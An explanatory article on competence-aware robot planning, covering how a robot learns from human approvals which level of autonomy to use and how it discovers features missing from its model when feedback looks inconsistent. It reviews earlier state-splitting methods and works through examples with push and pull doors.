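# How a robot finds the feature missing from its model when human feedback looks inconsistent

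## How a robot learns from people when to act alone

A semi-autonomous robot does part of its work alone and depends on a person for the rest. For example, a delivery robot in an office building can carry parcels along a corridor without help, but it may have to ask a person for approval before it opens a closed door. The robot can learn from the answers which doors it may open by itself, so it needs to ask less often over time.

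Suppose this robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and its software records only whether a door is open or closed. The person who answers its requests approves every push door and refuses every pull door. If the building has as many push doors as pull doors, the robot's log contains a single situation, "closed door", with about as many approvals as refusals. Although every answer was correct, the answers look random in the log, so the robot has no basis for opening any door alone.

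The push and pull doors come from *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020). A competence-aware system (CAS) is a planning model in which a robot chooses both an action and a level of autonomy, meaning how much human involvement the action needs. The robot learns from human feedback which level suits each situation. The same group's later work on missing features builds on this model.

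### States, actions and costs

A CAS is built on an ordinary planning problem, called a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the robot must reach a goal at the least expected cost when actions have uncertain results. A state is a feature vector, a list of values for the features that the designers chose to include. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, describes a campus simulation in which a state holds the robot's location, its heading and some facts about any obstacle in front of it. Each action has a cost, and a transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A plan, or policy, assigns an action to every state. Its expected cost from a given state is the cost of the next action plus the expected cost from wherever that action leads, and the planner picks the policy with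 the lowest expected cost.

Designers leave features out of a robot's model on purpose, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features and nobody knows in advance which features will matter to the person giving feedback. The simulated robot can sense a door's size, its colour and whether it has a handle, but at first its planner uses only whether the door is open or closed.

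In the door example, a robot that kept a separate record for each door would soon find that people always approve at one door and always refuse at another. But it would have to learn every door in every building from scratch. In a large environment the robot visits many states only rarely, and Basich and colleagues stress that it must then generalise from earlier feedback. Once it pools its records across doors, it again confuses push doors with pull doors.

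### Levels of autonomy and feedback signals

The standard version of the model has four levels of autonomy and four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override and no feedback. The level at which the robot acts determines which signals it can receive.

| Level | What the person does | Possible signals | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, human control | Performs the action, by hand or by remote control | No feedback | The robot ends up where the person takes it |
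| l1, prior approval | Answers a request before the action starts | Approval or disapproval | After approval the robot acts; after disapproval it stays in the same state |
| l2, supervision | Watches and can take over | Override or no feedback | The robot acts, unless the person takes over |
| l3, no supervision | Nothing | No feedback | The robot acts |

At l2 the robot can learn from the absence of a signal, because it means a supervisor who could have taken over did not. The details vary between papers. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the fullest account of the model, also allows an override at l3, because a person sitting in a self-driving car can still seize the wheel when they aren't required to watch. In that version, an action approved at l1 also runs under supervision.

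An autonomy profile lists the levels the robot may use for each state and action, and the planner considers only policies that stay within the list. In the 2020 campus simulations, the list for doors and crosswalks contained only l0 and l1 at the start, while open ground allowed l3. The robot must get a person's permission before it tries a level outside the list, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

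The robot learns a feedback profile, written λ, which estimates the probability of each signal given the state, the action and the level. The estimate also depends on the level of the previous action, since a person who has already been supervising may be less likely to intervene than one who has just turned to look. In the simulations, λ initially gives every signal the same probability. Each interaction then adds one labelled example, with the state, action and level as the data and the signal as the label. The person does no extra work to train the robot, because the labels come from approvals and overrides that the task already required.

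These predictions enter the plan through the transition function. At l1 the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

λ(approval) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s],

where the bracket equals 1 if s′ is the same state as s and 0 otherwise. In words, the robot multiplies the chance of a yes by the chance that the action then leads to s′, and it adds the chance of a no to the probability of staying put. The formula for l2 has the same shape, with "no feedback" in the place of approval and, in the place of staying put, the robot's estimate of where a person who takes over would bring it.

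At the closed doors λ(approval) is 0.5, so the model gives every request an even chance of success. A refusal doesn't change the state, so the model gives a second request at the same door an even chance too. In reality, the first request succeeds at a push door, and every request fails at a pull door. The driving simulation of 2022 prevents endless repetition by making a refused car choose a different action, but the prediction that led to the request remains wrong.

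### Competence and level-optimality

A CAS counts three kinds of cost. The first is the cost of the action itself, as in any planning problem. The second is any cost added by operating at a given level of autonomy, such as the time a vehicle spends waiting for a remote operator. The third is the person's time, effort or stress. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum.

Competence is then the least costly level of autonomy for an action in a state, given the person's true feedback probabilities:

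χ(s, a) = argmin over l of q(s, (a, l); λᴴ).

Here λᴴ stands for the true probabilities, which the robot can only estimate, and q is the total expected cost of taking action a at level l in state s and following the best plan afterward. "Argmin" means the level with the smallest such cost.

Competence in this unusual sense depends on both the robot and the person. A robot that handles push doors perfectly still has low competence at them if the person wrongly believes it will break them and always refuses permission. One reason Basich and colleagues give for this definition is that it needs no arbitrary pass mark for when a machine counts as competent. Competence is also not always the highest level the person permits, because a nervous supervisor who keeps taking over can make l2 worse than asking first.

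Level-optimality is the share of states in which the robot acts at its competence. A CAS that does so in every state is level-optimal.

We can quantify the problem with the doors using the costs that Basich and colleagues set for a simulated car. The cost to the person was 10 for taking control, 2 for answering a request, 1 for supervising and 0 at l3. A refusal cost the system a further 3, and an override a further 10. Suppose that the same costs apply to the delivery robot, that each attempt to open a door costs 1, and that the person will not permit l3 for closed doors in general, because the robot would be unable to open half of them. The expected cost of getting through a door is then as follows.

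| Level | Push door | Pull door | "Closed door", half push and half pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| l1 | 3 | No limit, as approval never comes | 9 |
| l2 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| l3 | 1 | Impossible | Not permitted |

The cost at l1 is 9 because the expected number of requests in the model is two, at an average cost of 4.5 each. If the robot could tell the doors apart, its competence would be l3 at push doors and l0 at pull doors. Since it cannot, the lowest-cost permitted level for "closed door" is l2, supervision. The robot will settle there and count as level-optimal, although supervision is not the lowest-cost level for any actual door in the building. The person supervises unnecessarily at push doors and has to step in every time at pull doors.

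A robot that cannot distinguish push doors from pull doors incurs an average cost of 7 per door, against 6 for one that can distinguish them. The larger loss comes from its choice of route. A planner with the distinction would accept a fairly long detour through two push doors, at a cost of 1 each, to avoid a pull door at 11, but a planner that assigns 7 to every closed door will take the route with the fewest doors. With these costs, once more than nine in ten closed doors are pull doors, l0 becomes the lowest-cost level for all closed doors, and the robot hands over even the few it could have pushed open.

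### Why convergence does not help

Learning in a CAS can work well. In one of the March 2020 simulations, a robot repeated the same delivery across a campus. In the first episode, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By episode 150, after roughly 275 feedback signals, it had stopped asking. It performed 87.5% of its actions without supervision and left the other 12.5% to the person. Basich and colleagues also proved that a CAS converges to level-optimality in the limit if the robot keeps receiving feedback in every state and some further conditions hold.

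The theorem takes the states in the robot's model as given. At the closed doors, λ converges to the true frequency of approval for "closed door", which is one half. Further answers only make the robot more certain of that figure. The person's reliability doesn't change it either. Basich and colleagues measure consistency (ε) as the lowest probability that the person gives the correct signal for a situation, where the situation includes every feature that the person takes into account. If a person answers correctly 95% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite answer, push doors bring approval in 95% of cases and pull doors in 5%, so the average over equal numbers of both is still 50%. A perfectly consistent person produces the same average, and so does one who answers by tossing a coin. The robot therefore cannot tell from the estimate alone whether a person is careless or is carefully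 using a feature that its model lacks.

In March 2020, while discussing their assumption that people give consistent feedback, Basich and colleagues pointed out that a robot unaware of the relevant features may perceive perfectly consistent answers as random. Their example is the push and pull doors. They added that the system will still converge to its competence in that case, "possibly low competence". The 2022 article repeats the passage but specifies that the robot converges to its competence for the state features it uses. Convergence therefore guarantees that the robot will do as well as its description of the world allows, however coarse that description is.

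A robot's level-optimality score depends on the set of states used to compute it. A robot that works under supervision at every door gets a perfect score if the states record only "closed door", but it scores zero on both push doors and pull doors if the states distinguish between them.

In the door example, the missing feature concerns what the robot can physically do, but a person may have other kinds of reasons for refusing. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, July 2020) describes a robot that judges a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles nearby, while its human supervisor also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather. The robot's model therefore cannot account for a sensible refusal at an empty crosswalk on a blind corner. Such confusion can push a system down to l0. In the paper's simulated driving experiments, a CAS with a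 fixed set of features learned to leave a large part of its state space to full human control, because it could not tell under which conditions the person would take over.

Better estimates within the old states cannot fix this, so the states have to change. The March 2020 paper lists using human feedback to identify missing features as future work. Basich and colleagues took this up in July, observing that the convergence result "says nothing about the quality" of the competence a system converges to. Their method searches for states in which the feedback stays unpredictable (indiscriminate states) and for unused features that would make it predictable (discriminators). The 2023 dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* presents this refinement of the states as one of several ways to relax the basic model's assumptions. Its other chapters cover multiple human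 operators and people who react to what they expect the robot to do next.

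## Splitting a state when its outcomes disagree: work before 2020

If one state in a model keeps producing conflicting outcomes, it probably merges several situations that differ in reality, and the remedy is to split it. This is the inference the delivery robot needs at its closed doors, and it is almost thirty years older than competence-aware systems. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, developed several versions of it from 1991 onward. Researchers in planning and verification developed similar procedures that start with a complete model instead of with experience.

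### Perceptual aliasing

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called the underlying problem perceptual aliasing, meaning any overlap between the world and an agent's internal representation of it. One internal state can represent several states of the world, and one state of the world can produce several internal states, depending on where the sensors point. The first case causes the harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only forward but needs to know whether a battery charger is behind it to decide whether to back up.

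Whitehead and Ballard illustrated the problem with a small task that has seven positions in a row, numbered 0 to 6, and a goal at the end worth 5,000. The value falls by a fifth with each extra step from the goal, so position 5 is worth 4,000 and position 2 is worth 2,048. If the sensors give the same reading at both positions, the agent's estimate for the merged state settles between the two values and is wrong for both positions.

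An agent at position 3 then values position 4, which is ahead of it, at only 0.8 times the merged state, because the merged state is still one step further on. Position 2, which is behind the agent, looks like the merged state and so appears more valuable, and the agent turns back. Once it rarely reaches position 5, the inflated estimate falls and the agent goes forward again. That restores the inflated estimate, so learning never settles.

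The best action at positions 2 and 5 is the same, so merging them might have seemed harmless. But the averaged value misleads the agent at neighbouring positions, much as the average cost of 7 per closed door misled the delivery robot's route planner. Whitehead and Ballard therefore called an internal state consistent only if one action is the best in every situation it represents and has the same long-run value in all of them. (This is a property of a state, unlike the consistency ε of a person's feedback.)

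Their method for detecting inconsistent states relied on a world without chance. In such a world, an estimate of reward that averages over different situations will sooner or later be higher than what the agent receives. Whenever this happened, the algorithm reset the estimate to zero. A simulated robot that earned a reward for picking up a green block shifted its attention four times before each move, looking for a view of the scene whose estimate did not turn out too high. The algorithm did not add features, so it works only if every situation already has at least one consistent view, and the delivery robot's planner has none at a closed door.

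Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a milder rule, which lowered a state's value in proportion to how much its outcomes varied, but it performed poorly. One reason they gave was that an agent does not meet the merged situations equally often, so even a badly inconsistent state may show little variation. The same is true of human feedback. A robot that meets nineteen push doors for every pull door will log 95% approvals at "closed door", which looks like consistent approval with an occasional mistake.

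### Statistical tests for a split

A real robot's outcomes vary by chance, so it makes no sense to reset an estimate after a single outcome that is worse than expected. *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) compares neural networks with the G algorithm, which uses statistics to decide when to split a state. The algorithm begins by treating the whole world as one state. For each input bit, a feature that is either on or off, it keeps running statistics of the rewards and long-run values that the agent obtained with the bit on and with the bit off. It then uses a t-test to check whether the averages for on and off differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the algorithm splits the state on that bit and repeats the procedure in each half. The result is a decision tree with learned values at its leaves.

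In one of Chapman and Kaelbling's test domains, G reliably found the best policy, while a neural network trained by backpropagation failed in every run, across many parameter settings. But G examines one bit at a time, so it can miss bits that matter only in combination. Suppose a person approves left-hand doors on weekdays and right-hand doors at weekends. If the log holds equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the side nor the day predicts approval on its own, and G finds nothing to split on.

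In the 1990s, Andrew McCallum added memory, so that an agent could also distinguish two situations by what had happened just before. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, his agent splits a state only when doing so helps it predict utility, the reward it can expect from then on. It therefore builds only as much memory as its task requires. The method was slow and could not solve some tasks that required memory of more than one time step.

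McCallum's 1996 *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* described U-Tree, which removed that limit and also let the agent select individual features.

1. The agent stores every experience in order of time, as a record of the action, what the agent sensed and the reward.
2. A tree sorts these records by their features. Each leaf of the tree is one internal state and holds the estimated value of each action there.
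3. Below each leaf, the algorithm grows provisional branches, called the fringe, which sort the leaf's records by a further feature. This can be something the agent senses now or something it sensed or did a few steps earlier.
4. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the future rewards of the records in different branches. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can detect differences in spread as well as in the average.
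5. If the test indicates that the records come from different distributions, the branches become permanent and the algorithm grows a new fringe beneath them.

Because the agent keeps its raw experiences, a new leaf has data from the start. A fringe more than one level deep also lets U-Tree find combinations of features, such as the side of the door and the day of the week.

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated highway, where a car had to weave between slower and faster trucks. The agent could look along one lane at a time or move into the lane it was looking at. It lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point while a faster truck honked behind it, and it gained 0.1 for clear progress. Its sensors could produce more than 2,500 different readings, and some situations required memory of three steps. A fixed three-step memory would have needed more than 15 billion states (2,500³).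 U-Tree learned the task with 143 states and drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

The same kind of test can show whether inconsistent answers come from a careless person or a missing feature, which the overall approval rate cannot show. Suppose the delivery robot has logged 40 answers at closed doors from a person who answers correctly 95% of the time. The log also records each door's colour, its size and how it opens, all of which the robot's planner ignores. The robot can sort the answers by each feature in turn.

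| Candidate split | Approvals in first group | Approvals in second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push or pull | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Red or blue | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| Large or small | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.10 |

With only two possible answers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is the difference between the two approval rates. All three rows would probably show small gaps if the person were tossing a coin, or if the person were answering carefully for a reason the robot had not recorded at all. No test on these three features can distinguish those two cases.

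### Choosing among sets of features

Another approach is to compare predictors that each use a different set of features. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) introduces it with a story about a newcomer to a town with k weather forecasters. Every morning each forecaster announces a probability of rain, and the newcomer, who sees only whether it rains, must work out whom to trust. In feature selection, each "meteorologist" is one of the predictors, and it learns its probabilities from data.

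The algorithm scores a prediction by its squared error, (h − z)², where h is the predicted probability and z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is p, the average score is

(h − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from chance and is the same for every predictor, so the one that predicts the true probability has the lowest error in the long run. At the closed doors, a predictor that distinguishes push from pull would forecast approval with probability 0.95 or 0.05, for an average error of 0.0475. A predictor that uses only the colour would always forecast 0.5, for an error of 0.25.

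As long as the remaining predictors roughly agree, the algorithm uses their forecast. When they disagree, it outputs "unknown", observes the outcome and updates a running comparison for each pair whose forecasts clearly differ. After enough comparisons, it discards the worse of the pair. Diuk and colleagues proved that these comparisons require on the order of (k/a²) ln(k/f) observations, where a is the required accuracy and f is the tolerated chance of failure. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. The predictors need further observations to learn their own probabilities.

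Most of the computation comes from the number of candidate feature sets. If the designer knows that at most three features matter, there are 120 sets of three to consider with ten features and 4,060 with thirty.

Diuk and colleagues tried the method on a small LEGO robot whose commands had opposite effects on two kinds of terrain. The robot had four candidate ways of dividing the floor into terrains, only one of them correct. A robot that received the correct division from the start earned the most reward. The robot that had to choose came second and learned the same policy. One that used all four divisions at once also learned the best policy eventually, but its total reward had fallen below −28 by then, compared with 0.75 for each well-run episode. A robot with a wrong division never learned to reach the goal. The experiment shows that the selection works when the correct division is among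 the candidates, but because the terrains and sensors were artificial, it doesn't show how often that would be the case outside the laboratory.

### Learning from a failed plan

All these learners need many trials before they split a state. A planner with a detailed model of the world can find a missing distinction from a single failure by using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which computer scientists first developed to verify hardware and software. In 2023, *Cartesian Abstractions and Saturated Cost Partitioning in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Seipp and Steinmetz) extended the method to stochastic shortest path problems, the class of planning problem on which a CAS is built.

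The planner begins with a very coarse model, typically one that merges all states into a single abstract state. It finds the best plan in the coarse model and then checks that plan step by step against the detailed one. The check can fail in three ways:

- the plan calls for an action that is impossible in the actual state;
- the action is possible but leads somewhere the coarse model did not predict;
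- the plan stops in a state that is not a goal.

Any of these means that an abstract state contains situations that must be separated for the plan to work. The planner looks for a variable whose value in the actual state differs from what the plan required, splits the abstract state on that variable, and plans again.

For the delivery robot, a coarse plan might be "push the closed door and go through". When the planner checks this plan at a pull door, it finds that pushing is impossible. Opening direction is the variable that differs, so the planner splits closed doors into push doors and pull doors. Klößner and colleagues prove that if this loop of checking and splitting runs to completion, it ends with the correct minimum expected cost.

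The method can identify the missing variable because the detailed model already contains it. The planner left it out only to save computation. A robot that cannot explain a person's refusals has no such model, because the distinction it needs is in the person's head. The robot can infer from a refusal that a plan failed, but not which variable was responsible.

### When two states may share an entry

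Bisimulation addresses the opposite question of when a planner may safely merge two states. In the definition that Ruan, Comanici and colleagues (2015), in *Representation Discovery for MDPs Using Bisimulation Metrics*, use, states s and s′ are bisimilar if two conditions hold for every action a:

R(s, a) = R(s′, a), and T(s, a, C) = T(s′, a, C) for every class C of bisimilar states.

Here R is the immediate reward and T(s, a, C) is the total probability of landing in C. Bisimilar states therefore behave alike both now and in the future. Although the definition uses classes of bisimilar states to define bisimilar states, an algorithm can build the classes from the top down. It puts all states in one group, splits the group wherever rewards differ, and then keeps splitting wherever the chances of reaching the existing groups differ.

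This standard is stricter than Whitehead and Ballard's, which concerns only the best action. A bisimulation metric extends it to states that are nearly alike by measuring how far apart they are. Ruan and colleagues showed that if the splitting stops after n rounds, the error in any state's estimated value is at most γⁿM/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount per step and M is the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and M = 1, this bound is about 0.5 after 50 rounds. After 10 rounds it is about 35, which is uninformative because no state can be worth more than 10.

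In a model of how doors move, a red push door and a blue push door are bisimilar if they lead to equivalent places. A push door and a pull door are not. A designer who used bisimilarity to choose features would therefore keep the opening direction and drop the colour, which would be right for a robot that works without people.

### Blind spots

Work that began in 2018 added human data to the search. Ramakrishnan, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that learns its behaviour in a simulator and then acts in the real world, where a feature missing from the simulator matters. The agent can't predict its own mistakes because it can't tell situations where its behaviour is safe from those where it isn't. The paper calls the unsafe situations blind spots.

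The method gathers feedback from an oracle, a source of correct behaviour such as a human expert, which either demonstrates the task or corrects the agent. Each piece of feedback becomes a label for the agent's current state, marking its behaviour there as acceptable or mistaken. These labels conflict for the same reason as the answers at "closed door". Mistakes are also much rarer than acceptable behaviour, which makes them hard to learn. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore combine the conflicting labels for each state, train a classifier that extends the result to states without feedback, and calibrate its estimates so they can serve as probabilities. While working, the agent asks the oracle for help where the classifier predicts a blind spot.

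On two test domains, this method predicted blind spots better than the baselines, and the agent could use the predictions to ask for help selectively and avoid errors. The kind of feedback also affected which blind spots were found, as one would expect, because a demonstration shows what the expert would do but not whether the agent's own choice would also have been acceptable.

The classifier locates the problem but doesn't give the agent the missing feature. If "closed door" is a blind spot, the agent will call for help at both push doors and pull doors, however good the classifier becomes. In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues contrast the blind-spot work, which uses the learned information to hand control to a person safely, with their own method, which adds the missing feature to the planning model.

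### Permission as the conflicting evidence

In the earlier reinforcement learning work, an agent acted and then compared the rewards that followed. In 2020, the conflicting outcomes were instead a person's answers to the robot's requests. When a person refuses a request at l1, the robot's log records the refusal but not what would have happened at that door, so the robot can learn only from the pattern of answers.

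Suppose the person refuses red doors because they lead to meeting rooms, which has nothing to do with how the robot or the door moves. Bisimulation applied to the physics of the building would discard colour, the one feature that explains every refusal. A CAS avoids this in principle because its transition function includes the probability of approval, so red and blue doors are not bisimilar if that probability differs between them. But the robot can discover the difference only if it records the colour with each answer, even while its planner ignores colour.

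A robot's sensors cannot detect some of the reasons people refuse an action. Basich and colleagues mention black ice on a sidewalk, which a person may know about but a robot may be unable to perceive. They see it as an advantage that a CAS can respect a restriction without knowing the reason for it, because the person's knowledge then protects against risks the robot could not have worked out. But splitting states on recorded features, however many times, will not make such refusals predictable.

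The person's answer is a more direct signal than the total future reward that U-Tree's test compares. A designer could, in theory, count each refusal as a cost in that total, but at a closed door the total also depends on the length of the remaining route and on every later request. Basich and colleagues also assume that the robot's model of its physical surroundings and costs is already complete, so they use conflicting answers only to improve its predictions of the person, not of how doors behave.

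## From inconsistent approvals to a missing feature, 2020 to 2021

A robot that learns only from a person's answers needs a way to turn conflicting answers into a better description of its surroundings. Basich and colleagues published the first version of their method for this in July 2020, then revised it the following year and named it iterative state space refinement. Both versions search for indiscriminate states and discriminators, but differ in how much evidence the robot needs before it acts and how it chooses and tests a feature.

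### Active and inactive features

The complete feature space, F, contains everything the robot can find out from its sensors or outside sources. The active features, F̂, are those its planning model uses. The inactive features are the rest, F \ F̂. For the delivery robot, whether a door is open or closed is an active feature at first. The door's opening direction, colour and size are inactive, although the log records them with every answer. A fact the robot cannot sense or look up, such as the person's mood, is in neither group.

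### Consistency

The method relies on the person giving consistent feedback. In the 2021 version, Basich and colleagues assume that every situation has exactly one correct signal, f(s, a). Here s contains all the features that the person takes into account, together with the level of autonomy. A person is ε-consistent if

λᴴ(f(s, a) | s, a) ≥ ε for every state s and action a,

which means that the correct signal has a probability of at least ε in every situation. If that probability is always 1, the person is perfectly consistent.

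In the July 2020 paper, ε stood for the noise, so 0.05 there corresponds to a consistency of 0.95. A more serious problem was that the earlier definition required the person to give the same feedback each time the robot met the same state, where "the same state" meant the same entry in the robot's model. Read literally, the definition would fail the person who approves push doors and refuses pull doors at "closed door", even if they made no mistakes. The 2021 definition uses the person's own features, so a person can count as consistent even when their answers conflict in the robot's log, which is the case the method has to detect.

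### Indiscriminate states

A state s is indiscriminate if there is at least one action a for which

λ(σ | s, a) ≤ 1 − δ for every feedback signal σ.

A state is indiscriminate if the robot cannot predict any feedback signal there with a probability above 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, the discrimination slack. A smaller δ requires more confident predictions, so more states count as indiscriminate. In choosing δ, the designer balances keeping the planning model small against predicting the person's feedback well everywhere.

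The definition restricts δ to the range

1 − ε < δ < 1 − 1/|Σ|,

where |Σ| is the number of possible signals. If δ were below the lower limit, the robot would demand predictions more reliable than the person. It would keep looking for missing features even after it had found them all. If δ were above the upper limit, no state could ever be indiscriminate, because the most probable of |Σ| signals always has a probability of at least 1/|Σ|. For a person with a consistency of 0.95 and four signals, δ has to lie between 0.05 and 0.75. The upper limit is too generous for requests at l1, where only approval and disapproval are possible. One of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5, so any δ above 0.5 would flag nothing there.

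Basich and colleagues report in both papers that they set δ to 0.95 for their simulations, which must be a mistake. Their simulated person had a consistency of 0.95 and could give four signals, so this δ lies outside the range they set for it. With that δ, a state would be indiscriminate only if no signal had a probability above 0.05. Four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be that low, so the robot would never flag a state or add a feature. But the simulated robots did add features, so the program must have used a different value. Most likely 0.95 was the confidence threshold, 1 − δ, which would make δ 0.05.

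Even 0.05 is at the edge of the permitted range. If a person gave the correct signal exactly 95% of the time, the robot's estimate for a fully modelled state would be around 0.95 and would fall below the threshold about half the time. The simulated person was slightly more reliable, because the program chose the correct signal 95% of the time and otherwise picked at random among the possible signals, which sometimes gave the correct one. With two possible answers to a request, the person was correct 97.5% of the time.

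### Discriminators

A discriminator is any set of inactive features that would improve the feedback profile by at least α if the robot added it to the active features. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, and a larger α makes it harder for a feature to enter the model. The July 2020 definition also required that the addition not make any other state indiscriminate. Basich and colleagues dropped this condition in 2021, arguing that it was always met.

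A discriminator can contain several features because some features help only in combination. In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues suggest that the robot try single features first, then larger sets, until it finds a discriminator.

### The cycle

One run of the method has eight steps:

1. The robot collects the indiscriminate states for which it has enough feedback.
2. It picks one of them at random, or stops if there are none.
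3. It divides all its stored feedback into a training set (75%) and a validation set (25%).
4. It ranks the inactive features by how well they explain the training feedback for the chosen state, and keeps the best as candidates.
5. For each candidate, it trains a new feedback profile on the whole training set, with the candidate temporarily added to the active features.
6. It tests these profiles on the validation set and keeps the candidate whose profile predicts best.
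7. It checks whether this profile is good enough and sufficiently better than the current one.
8. If so, it makes the candidate an active feature, updates its model and plans again.

Each run adds at most one discriminator, and the robot can start another run once more feedback has arrived. The simulated robot in 2021 found all four features it lacked this way.

The robot uses the chosen state only in the fourth step. It trains and tests the new profiles on feedback from all states, and a new feature becomes part of the whole model. In the 2021 simulations, though, the robot kept a separate dataset for each action so it would not draw conclusions about crossing roads from answers about opening doors.

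### When the robot has enough feedback

As an illustration, suppose that the delivery robot has made 20 requests at closed doors. The person approved 11 and refused 9. The robot's log also contains each door's opening direction and colour:

| Feature value | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 11 | 0 |
| Pull | 0 | 9 |
| Red | 8 | 3 |
| Blue | 3 | 6 |

The current feedback profile predicts approval with a probability of about 0.55. With δ = 0.06, just inside the permitted range, the robot needs a prediction above 0.94, so "closed door" is indiscriminate.

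A low probability is not enough evidence of a missing feature, because the robot may have too little data. At the start, λ gives every signal the same probability, so every state without feedback meets the definition of an indiscriminate state. The July 2020 version therefore required a minimum number of visits to the state, which Basich and colleagues set at 30. After the 20 requests in the log, the robot would have to ask ten more times.

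In 2021, Basich and colleagues replaced the minimum with a likelihood test. For each signal, the robot assumes that it is the correct one for the state and calculates how probable the log would be with an ε-consistent person. If all of these probabilities are below a threshold pε, no single correct signal can plausibly explain the log.

Suppose that the person's consistency is 0.95 and that approval is the correct answer at every closed door. All 9 refusals must then be errors. The probability of exactly this split is

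C(20, 9) × 0.95¹¹ × 0.05⁹ ≈ 0.0000002,

or about 2 in 10 million. C(20, 9) = 167,960 is the number of ways to place 9 refusals among 20 answers. If refusal is the correct answer, the 11 approvals are the errors, and the probability is only about 5 in 10 billion. By contrast, if the log held only two approvals and one refusal, the probability would be 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 0.14. One mistake in three answers is unremarkable, so the robot should wait.

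The two rules can disagree in both directions. The table below compares them for four logs, with δ = 0.06 and an illustrative pε = 0.01.

| Approvals and refusals | Share of the most common answer | Minimum of 30 visits | Probability of the log | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | Wait | 0.14 | Wait |
| 3 and 3 | 0.50 | Wait | 0.002 | Flag |
| 11 and 9 | 0.55 | Wait | 0.0000002 | Flag |
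| 27 and 3 | 0.90 | Flag | 0.13 | Wait |

With the likelihood test, six evenly divided answers are enough to start the search. The test also prevents a false alarm in the last row, where a person who made three mistakes in 30 answers was only a little unlucky. In that case, the fixed minimum would make the robot search for a feature that doesn't exist.

The description of this test contains a second slip. In the text of the 2021 paper, Basich and colleagues write that the robot considers a state only if the probability of its log is at least pε, but in their pseudocode the robot considers it only if the probability is below pε. The text must be wrong, because under that rule the robot would ignore the 11 approvals and 9 refusals, which a single correct answer cannot explain, and investigate the two approvals and one refusal, which a single correct answer can explain. Basich and colleagues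 repeat both the text and the pseudocode in their 2022 article.

The 2021 paper gives no value for pε, and the choice matters more as the log grows, because any exact split of the answers becomes improbable when there are many possible splits. A person who is correct 95% of the time will most likely make 100 errors in 2,000 answers, but the probability of exactly 100 is only about 4%. With pε = 0.05, every log of that length would count as sufficient evidence of conflict, and only the condition on λ would prevent the robot from flagging the state. The robot could avoid this by calculating the probability of at least as many errors as it observed. For the 9 refusals, that probability is still about 2 in 10 million.

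### Choosing a feature by correlation

In the July 2020 version, the robot calculates how each value of each inactive feature correlates with each feedback signal across all training records for the chosen state and action. It uses the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no linear relationship. Basich and colleagues also tried two coefficients that compare rankings, Spearman's and Kendall's, but these did badly because neither the signals nor most features have a natural order.

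The robot turns the correlations into a score for each feature:

1. For every value of the feature, it takes the strongest correlation with any signal, ignoring the sign. A strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one.
2. It adds these figures up over all the values.
3. It divides the sum by the number of values.

Basich and colleagues took the strongest correlation because they preferred a feature that predicts one signal well over one that predicts several moderately well.

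To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot uses all 20 requests for this step. The correlation is 1 between "push" and approval and between "pull" and refusal, so the opening direction scores 1. The correlation is 0.39 between "red" and approval and between "blue" and refusal, so colour scores 0.39. In the simulations, the robot trained a new profile only for the highest-scoring feature, so here it would choose the opening direction and never try colour.

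Averaging over a feature's values puts some features at a disadvantage. Suppose there are ten light, ten medium and ten heavy doors, and the person refuses only the heavy ones. Size then determines every answer. "Heavy" has a correlation of 1 with refusal, but "light" and "medium" each have a correlation of only 0.5 with approval, so size scores an average of 0.67. If a two-valued feature that often accompanies heavy doors scored 0.7, the robot would choose that feature and not test size in the same run.

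### Choosing a feature with mRMR

In July 2020, Basich and colleagues had largely left aside the literature on feature selection and planned to make use of it later. In 2021 they replaced their score with mRMR, short for "minimum redundancy, maximum relevance", a method that Peng, Long and Ding published in 2005. It selects features one at a time. In its standard form, the next feature f is the one with the highest value of

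I(f; feedback) − average of I(f; g) over the features g already selected.

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the feature's relevance, and the second is its redundancy, or how much of its information the selected features already contain.

With 11 approvals and 9 refusals, the answer to a request at a closed door has 0.99 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as a coin toss, which has 1 bit. Knowing the opening direction removes all of this uncertainty, so the direction's relevance is 0.99. The relevance of colour is only 0.11, because knowing the colour still leaves 0.88 bits. mRMR therefore selects the opening direction first. In this log, the opening direction matches the answers exactly, so colour shares as much information with the direction as with the answers. Its redundancy is also 0.11,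 and its score for second place falls to zero.

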